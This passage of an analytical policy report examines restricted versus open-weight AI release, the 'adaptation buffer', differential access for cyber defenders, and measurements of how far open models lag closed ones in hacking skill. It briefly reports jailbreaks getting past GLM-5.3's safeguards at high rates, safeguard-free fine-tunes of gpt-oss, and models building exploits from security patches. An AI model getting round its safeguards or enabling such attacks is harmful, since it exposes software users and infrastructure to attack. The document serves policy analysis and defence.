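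Removing a skill from an open model also removes it for everyone. A security team in Hugging Face's position would get the same weakened model as a criminal, whereas a closed developer can give vetted defenders the full version. The method is therefore less attractive for cybersecurity, where many legitimate users need the skill. It may suit the dangerous parts of biology better, since very few people have a good reason to make a virus more deadly and defences take years to build. In his statement, Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as one promising way to make open weights safer.

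## Buying time: the revised case for restricted access

Open models improved so quickly after 2022 that some supporters of restricted access changed their argument for it. Shevlane had described structured access as a way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. By 2025 others were arguing that restrictions can only delay the spread, and that their value depends on how society uses the delay.

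OpenAI had already used the staged release of GPT-2 to gain time for study and discussion. The later argument calls for much more work outside AI companies, such as securing power grids and stockpiling protective equipment.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Staged release and structured access target the second step. Bernardi and colleagues wanted more effort on the last three, which society can influence even when it can't control who has the model.

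Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, steals secret documents and sells them to a foreign state. The company and the government could respond at three points:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or riskier. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and the state can make punishment more likely.
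- **Defence** stops the use from succeeding. The company can train staff to recognise suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a theft. The company can keep some false documents among the real ones, so that the buyer doesn't know which to trust.

None of these measures requires anyone to restrict a model. They also don't interfere with its good uses, whereas a filter that blocks virology questions may hinder students and scientists as well as terrorists.

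Bernardi and colleagues thought restrictions would become less practical as training got cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered to train an equally good model for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. If costs keep falling, a government that wants to control a capability will eventually have to supervise very small groups and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues considered impractical and undesirable.

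They compare adaptation to flood defences, which people build because efforts to cut carbon emissions won't prevent all climate change. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account by one of the paper's authors, uses the example of cars. Around 1970, seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving began to bring road deaths down, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. This is good evidence that societies can learn to live with a dangerous technology. But road deaths had risen for decades before then, and AI is spreading much faster than cars did.

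The paper presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions and does not estimate how well any particular measure would work. It also doesn't cover how to time adaptation and restrictions relative to each other, which was Toner's main subject.

### Toner's argument against permanent denial

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner replies to the nonproliferation strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She accepts most of their reasoning, agreeing that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new biological weapon, that some terrorists would try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models with these capabilities away from the public indefinitely.

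Her reason is that training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it.

Estimates for older models give an idea of how quickly training costs can fall. Clark's figures for GPT-2 imply an almost threefold fall each year, and the tenfold fall for GPT-3 over two years is slightly faster. If an ability first costs $100 million to reach and the cost then falls threefold every year, it would cost about $11 million after two years, $1.2 million after four and $140,000 after six. Newer models may not follow the same curve, but even a much slower fall would let many more groups afford the ability.

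A government trying to deny this ability to terrorists would start by watching a handful of giant companies. Six years later it would have to watch everyone who could raise $140,000, intruding on far more people while still missing more of the dangerous ones. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first guard a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

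She therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A **frontier target** is the most advanced models at any given time. Governments can keep track of these because only a few organisations can afford to train them. A **fixed-capability target** is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the American power grid or make smallpox in a garage. Preventing misuse means targeting a fixed capability, because the ability remains just as dangerous after more advanced models appear.

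Export controls on chips are a more realistic way to limit who can build a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips, the scale needed to train a frontier model, than to prevent small-scale use. They can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement.

Toner is a little unfair to Hendrycks and his co-authors when she says they explicitly want to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, since they had described nonproliferation as a way to gain time. She acknowledges that many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, turn out to want something close to her own position, such as delaying the open release of new capabilities by a year or two.

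### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes instead making good use of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. NTIA's "policymaking runway" was a similar idea, but Toner's buffer can begin before any model has the capability.

Suppose tests in January show that AI will soon be able to carry out a certain attack. A closed model can do it in July, and an open-weight model can do it the following March. The open-weight lag is eight months, but the adaptation buffer is 14. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen it:

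- **Delay the end.** Developers can keep new frontier models private for a time, as most already do, and governments can take limited measures to slow the spread of a specific capability. If these steps put off the open model by four months, the buffer in the example grows to 18 months.
- **Bring forward the start.** Better forecasts give an earlier warning. Toner praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people to make biological weapons. If such a trial had revealed the danger three months sooner, society would have had three more months to prepare without anyone restricting anything.

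She thought one buffer period had already begun, because OpenAI had reported in 2025 that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

For cybersecurity, Toner suggests that governments teach the operators of critical infrastructure about AI-driven attacks, encourage companies to build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers can get them, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and investing in vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses. She notes that she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

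A delay would help with some measures on the list more than others. Within a 14-month buffer, a government could buy masks or require DNA screening, but it could not count on developing a universal flu vaccine. Anthropic warned in a July 2026 statement that defences against biological weapons may take years. A delay long enough for software defences could therefore be too short for biological ones.

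Toner acknowledges her plan's limits. If AI advances very fast, society may face several new threats at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about its chances in that case. Someone could also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Infrastructure operators may also be too slow to change.

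She also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience of adapting when a new technology gives criminals better tools, but none of dealing with machines more intelligent than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues are more hopeful. Their three examples of risks to which society might adapt are election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers.

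### Differential access: giving defenders a capability first

Somebody still has to decide who may use the restricted models during the buffer. In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed an answer for cybersecurity. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) recall that they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" for it. The aim is to make the gap between defenders and attackers as wide as possible by deciding who can use AI's cyber capabilities, and when.

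IAPS set out three approaches, which become stricter as the model becomes more capable:

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The risk is low, or open models can already do as much | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or fairly high | Vetted users, in tiers |
| Deny by default | The model could, for instance, let a small criminal group attack like a state | A few carefully chosen defenders |

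To choose between them, a developer first tests the model's skills on a scale from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). If the model scores 2 in one area and 5 in another, the developer should base its choice on the 5. The developer then considers how well each group of defenders could use and protect the capability, and how many other people depend on that group's security.

A managed scheme might give operating system makers nearly unrestricted use of the model. Smaller security companies could use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan a whole attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version with its safeguards.

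Even "deny by default" allows some access. IAPS feared that if a developer withheld a capability from everyone, a hostile state might steal it or develop its own, and defenders would then face attacks they had never been able to practise against. If an organisation can't safely be given the model, the model's operator could use it to stage a realistic attack on that organisation and report the weaknesses.

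Earlier schemes mostly aimed to screen out users who were likely to do harm. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's reviewers wanted to know how a customer would prevent misuse of GPT-3. IAPS also wanted developers to seek out the defenders who would do the most good with a model and help them adopt it. Its scheme gives a restriction a natural end, because a developer whose model is no better than the open ones has little reason not to promote it.

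Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber have since put parts of the idea into practice. Ee and Kraprayoon welcomed them as a way to gain time, but said that restricted access also delays the benefits of new models, makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims about those models, and creates a divide between organisations with and without the best AI.

They also warned that a head start achieves little by itself, citing China's response to Covid-19. Strict lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but Chinese vaccines were less effective than the Western mRNA ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help most, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send people to install them.

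### Tiers for open weights

IAPS concentrated on defenders in one field. Two other proposals would set tiers for AI models in general, including those with open weights.

Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels wrote *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025 and posted it again in February 2026. Under their proposal, developers could publish a model's weights only as far as they can show that this is safe. Most models could remain open. If a model crosses a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, researchers with verified credentials could apply to download it, much as they now apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it without getting the weights, in a closed computing environment called a sandbox. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

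The paper's main criticism is that each developer now applies its own standard. In 2025 Anthropic took special precautions with its closed model Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anybody could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the ability to help make such weapons, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but nobody had a common test that could have determined whether it was.

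Verified downloads are the weakest part of the plan because a single recipient can leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. A leaked medical database is also a serious problem, but leaked weights let anyone who obtains them run the model without safeguards. The sandbox is safer because users can't download the weights.

Toh and Jain proposed their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model in September 2026. It has three tiers, which they name after what people would use the systems for:

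- **AI for Learning** is for students, teachers and the general public. The models have deliberately limited abilities, and their weights can be open.
- **AI for Exploration** is for researchers, developers and businesses. Users of the stronger models would have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** is for vetted organisations. The weights stay private, and the operator records every use.

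A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier, because a good rating in one respect can't make up for a dangerous one in another. For example, a tutoring program might rate 1 for its modest knowledge, harmless subject and educational purpose, but 3 for autonomy because it can run for long periods and take actions on the internet without supervision. It would belong in the frontier tier.

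The scheme doesn't settle whether a model should leave the frontier tier as better ones appear. Toh and Jain define the tier partly as systems "at or near the frontier", which suggests that it should. But they also want tests for dangerous abilities to decide the boundary, and a model that can help somebody make a weapon will still be able to do so in five years. If the tier moves with the frontier, the dangerous ability eventually becomes public whether or not anyone has prepared for it. If the tier stays where it is, regulators face the growing task that Toner described. Toh and Jain accept that weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect their scheme to make the spread of frontier models rarer and more costly without ending it.

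### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The table compares Shevlane's original case with the one that Toner, Ee and Kraprayoon make.

| | The case in 2022 | The case by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Let people use a model's safe abilities and keep the dangerous ones from spreading | Delay the spread of a dangerous ability while society prepares |
| Duration | As long as the developer keeps the model on its own servers | Until defences are ready, or until others publish an equally capable model |
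| Who gets in | Customers whose purpose the developer approves, and researchers | The defenders on whom most people depend, then others |
| What counts as success | The developer blocks harmful uses, and nobody copies the model | Defenders fix the main weaknesses before attackers get the ability |

A restriction can succeed by the standard of 2022 and fail by that of 2026. This happens if a developer guards a model perfectly for a year but hospitals and power companies don't repair their systems. The reverse happens if they repair their systems during that year and the model then leaks. The newer standard is more realistic, but a developer can't meet it alone, and outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a restriction is working.

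The revised case also allows one temporary restriction to follow another, since each model with new abilities can be a reason for a new one. A company could therefore keep its best model closed every year and truthfully say each time that it was only buying time. This would also suit its commercial interests, so the argument needs some evidence that defenders are using the time.

### Who changed their mind?

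Jack Clark's 2024 essay on GPT-2 discussed the mistakes of 2019 and also questioned the policies that people with similar worries were proposing in 2024. He increasingly disagreed with plans to license AI development or to make it harder to publish large open models. He argued that governments rarely give up powers, so nobody should give them new ones on the basis of a confident prediction. He still supported government monitoring of what AI can do, and accepted that strong regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected. Anthropic, which he co-founded, has since restricted its own models, which a company can do without wanting a licensing law.

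In 2023, Markus Anderljung and his co-authors proposed a falling compute threshold that would have brought ever-smaller developers under oversight. A year later, a paper by Bernardi and colleagues, with Anderljung as senior author, called such oversight undesirable. His emphasis had changed, but he still supported restrictions, and he had already expressed doubts about them in 2023.

Toby Shevlane and Elizabeth Seger had less to revise, because both had accepted in 2023 that restrictions might be temporary, Shevlane in his dissertation and Seger in the paper she led on open-sourcing. Irene Solaiman's gradient of release options did not depend on keeping any model closed permanently. In 2025 her work turned to who can afford to run a model once it is available.

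In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, was still defending that release. OpenAI had just published a new account of its approach to safety, in which it described its caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to the model's abilities and linked that caution to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage replied that no such belief had motivated the release, and that OpenAI had published the model step by step and shared what it learned. He feared the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of danger before agreeing to any caution.

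The record mostly supports Brundage, since the misuses OpenAI listed in 2019 had nothing to do with a sudden leap to human-level AI. But he overstated how closely the release matched OpenAI's later practice, because the company did not commit to releasing the model in stages until three months after the announcement.

The revised argument comes more from newcomers to this debate than from earlier participants who changed their position. Toner, IAPS, the Centre for Future Generations, and Toh and Jain had not previously argued for structured access, so they had no earlier case to retract.

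### Altman's remark and gpt-oss

Sam Altman's change of position had more to do with competition. On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention, he answered questions on Reddit. eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* quotes one user asking whether OpenAI would consider releasing some model weights and publishing some research. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he also expected OpenAI's lead over its competitors to be smaller than before.

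He did not say that OpenAI had been wrong about misuse. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models and that OpenAI's shrinking lead made it harder to justify keeping everything closed.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The larger model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and nearly matches OpenAI's closed o4-mini in reasoning. The smaller one runs on a device with 16 gigabytes. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives several reasons for the release, including access for organisations that can't afford closed models and the spread of AI built in the United States.

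OpenAI could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release, so it first tested what harm an attacker might do with a modified version of the model. It had already filtered some dangerous material out of the training data. It then fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on specialised biology and cybersecurity data to make versions that refused nothing, and checked whether they reached the "High" danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that neither did. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the altered version, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do.

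This decision was more rigorous than the one over GPT-2, for which OpenAI had set no thresholds. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel still object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI used its own framework, had no external oversight, and compared the model with a baseline that keeps changing. Three groups of outside experts did review OpenAI's method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions, but they had no power to stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. People also made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, as OpenAI's tests had assumed they would.

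OpenAI kept its most valuable technology to itself, as Goldman (2025) points out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, so the release does not mean the company has converted to openness. It published abilities that were already close to public and kept its strongest models closed. A developer following the argument for buying time would do this, but a company protecting its revenue might well do the same.

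Some developers of open models now use similar reasoning. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American company Thinking Machines calls safe open weights a public good but accepts that nobody can reverse a release. It plans to test its models thoroughly, release them in stages and support defenders, so that the people who will have to deal with a model are better prepared when its weights become public.

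## How long does a restriction last before open-weight models catch up?

If anyone can download an equally capable model two weeks after a closed one appears, restricting the closed one delays criminals by two weeks, however well its developer guards the weights. If catching up takes two years, power companies and hospitals have time for much of what Toner recommends. Supporters and opponents of restriction therefore disagree first about how long the open-weight lag is. Shevlane's 2022 case depended on a long lag, while supporters of buying time think a delay of several months is worthwhile. Uren (2026) argued in a June cybersecurity newsletter published by Lawfare that open-weight models had advanced so far that the debate over restricting Mythos was already "moot".

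### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers usually measure the lag by testing an open model, finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and counting the days from the closed model's release to the publication of the open model's weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. The first closed model to reach its score was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

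By 3 December, Raschka put the same model 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The 64-day figure is how long people waited for an open model as good as Fable 5.1, while the 93-day figure is how old the best open model's level of ability had become. Some studies report the wait and others report the age, which explains part of the difference between their figures.

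Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, would not count. The method therefore tends to understate how far ahead the leading companies are.

The estimated lag depends even more on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Researchers also disagree about individual models. Raschka counts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, as matching OpenAI's GPT-4o, which came out 71 days earlier. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, used different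 tests for each period and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out.

Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, a problem known as weak elicitation. A determined user can write better prompts, connect the model to other software or fine-tune it, so an open model may become more dangerous months after its release. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security company Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system was already outperforming Mythos in several tests. If systems like Aisle's can outperform Mythos using weaker models, comparing the models alone overstates the lag.

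The lag of a single open-weight model is hard to measure precisely because the model's score is only an estimate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. A score at the bottom of that range would place the model below OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and so at least eight months behind, while a score at the top would place it about level with the best closed models on sale. The uncertainty in the lag is probably smaller than this range implies, since some errors affect all models alike, but a lag for a single model is still much less reliable than an average over several.

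### The AI Security Institute's hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI published the most careful public study of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in a dangerous skill. AISI used two methods to test the open-weight models most likely to lead in hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking weak encryption or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. AISI rated 18 as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for people with one to three years in the field, 19 for those with three to ten years, and eight for experts with more than ten. Each model got five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus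 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

The second test used simulated computer networks, which AISI calls cyber ranges. In one of these, "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when new.

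These two tests produced the headline figure of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

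The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| | Full run on a simulated network | Average narrow task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help with tasks that V4-Pro sometimes solves, but not with a step that it never gets past.

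AISI warned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched dated from February 2026 or earlier. The April jumps were some of the biggest AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

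### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of an open model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack exercise, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

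On a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary and did not use them to estimate how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking tests. Raschka estimates that on general tests it was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. A government relying on that figure would have greatly underestimated how far K3 trailed those models in hacking.

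### Why the estimates differ

Using a general index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with its October 2025 average of three months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a longer lag for hacking alone, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Raschka's December figure of 93 days is for general ability.

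It would be easy to conclude that open models are about three or four months behind in general and six or seven in hacking. GLM-5.2 shows why this is too simple. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, matches it with GPT-5.4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches it with an older model in general ability and a newer one in hacking:

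| Tester | What it tested | Closest closed model | Lag of GLM-5.2 at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

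The lag for a single model can be twice as long on one test as on another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

Some of the remaining difference comes from the date each estimate counts back from. According to Mantell and Stewart's summary for *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months before October. But Z.ai published the weights in late August, so the lag at release, which is what AISI measures, was about four and a half to five and a half months. That is well within AISI's range.

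A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the closed model can do, because the gap in ability can grow while the lag stays the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and put open models 4.4 months behind. At the rate closed models were improving, this meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the length of those tasks doubled every three months, the same lag would mean a ratio of almost 2.8.

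At least one projection of the trend has already proved wrong. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the change in the gap over time to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### The turning point: DeepSeek R1

*How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek's V3 almost ten months behind the closed frontier in December 2024, the widest gap in its data. Raschka puts R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, 130 days behind. The two figures come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index, so they are only roughly comparable, but the change is large given that DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further.

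R1 mattered because it matched a new kind of model, although Llama 3.1 405B had a shorter lag by Raschka's figure. OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI had not published the method. DeepSeek produced a comparable model in about four months and released the weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Developers could no longer assume that keeping a new method secret would protect them for long.

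The lag has mostly stayed short since then. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the later leading open models lag by two to three and a half months in general ability.

### A worked example: Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). If open models lag by AISI's four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview's hacking skills between 7 August and 7 November. Epoch's general lag of four months would give 7 August.

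Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, after vetted security partners had examined the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The weights came out a little under five months after Mythos Preview. On 29 September, Anthropic's researchers concluded that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

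Anthropic has an interest in portraying a free rival as dangerous, but the finding is more believable because it also shortens the head start Anthropic can claim for its own restricted programme. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the match as close but not exact. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

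GLM-5.3 can also do damage outside benchmarks. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave it Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used these fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

By December, in the first half of the forecast period, an open model had roughly matched Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks. The evidence on long attacks against whole networks is weaker, and Mythos Preview's lead may have lasted longer there. AISI could check this by running GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on "The Last Ones". Either way, Uren's conclusion was premature. In June the best open model stalled at step 11 of that attack, so restricting Mythos Preview still kept some capability from criminals who relied on free models, though much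 less by September.

### What shortens the lag

In distillation, a developer that is behind trains its model on a leading model's answers. This lets it skip much of the leader's trial and error, but it can copy only the skills those answers contain. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than the best American models. This would make sense if K3 was trained partly on answers from public versions of closed models, because their safeguards block many hacking requests and so leave little hacking skill to copy. In that case, restricting dangerous answers would also slow down imitators.

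GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on this. Z.ai reports on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. As the company did more of this training, it found that the model's hacking skill grew faster than expected. Outsiders can't check what data Z.ai used. But if its account is right, training a model to program better can also make it better at hacking, without the developer copying anyone.

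Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computation over time, as Toner stressed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though it calls this figure speculative. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well (148.2 against 150.0) with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations, an eleventh as many.

An ability takes longer to reach people without expensive hardware. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. This figure may be more relevant for a lone criminal who can't rent bigger machines.

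### What might lengthen it

A shortage of computing power could hold back the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks both the most advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. So far the shortage has had no obvious effect on the lag. Epoch's figure for the general lag rose only from three months to four between 2025 and 2026, and AISI's figure for hacking fell.

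Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term race between open and closed models as more about economics than technical ability. It also suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers don't get from people who run downloaded copies of a model.

Developers could also stop publishing their best models. Alibaba, whose open Qwen models are among the most widely adapted, offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API, according to Epoch's data. If every Chinese developer had done the same, Raschka's figures suggest that the lag on 3 December would have been almost twice as long, because the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. All of them would have to stop, since one capable company that keeps publishing is enough to keep the lag short.

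### What finding would settle the dispute

A general capability index can't measure how long a restriction lasts, because nobody proposes to restrict general ability. Testers would need to choose one dangerous skill at a time, such as taking over a company network, and decide in advance what counts as having it. They would give closed and open models the same secret test and record when the first of each passed, including closed models that only the developer or its partners could use. They would have to fine-tune the open model as a serious attacker would, to avoid underestimating what it can do. Several rounds of this would show whether the five months for Mythos Preview were typical.

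The next step would be to compare the result with the time defenders take to repair the systems at risk. If open models regularly took five months to catch up and defenders needed three, the case for buying time would hold for that skill. If the lag fell to a few weeks, Uren would be right that restriction achieves little. If open models repeatedly failed to reproduce jumps like those of April 2026, Shevlane's original case for keeping dangerous abilities from spreading would look much stronger than it does now.

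Even a long lag would not prove that restricting access caused it. Developers of open-weight models would have needed some time to match Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had sold it to everyone through an API, although they could then have trained their own models on its answers. Comparing how quickly they match models that anyone can query with how quickly they match models restricted to partners would help show how much of the lag comes from the restriction.

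All the measured lags in dangerous skills are for hacking, where success is clear and testers can safely use a simulated network. AISI warns that its figures can't be applied to other abilities. Biology is the most important gap because defences there may take years to build. The lag is hard to measure because testers can't safely check whether a model's instructions for making a dangerous virus would work.

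## Do tiered access programmes give defenders a real advantage?

After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost five months passed before anyone could download a model about as good at turning software flaws into attacks. The delay helped defenders only if they used it to fix systems that attackers would otherwise have broken into. OpenAI and Anthropic ran programmes in 2026 to give defenders these capabilities first, an approach IAPS calls differential access. OpenAI set out to verify thousands of people, and Anthropic began with about 50 organisations.

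### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 because its safeguards were hindering legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix them or someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI therefore decided to consider who the user was as well as what they asked for.

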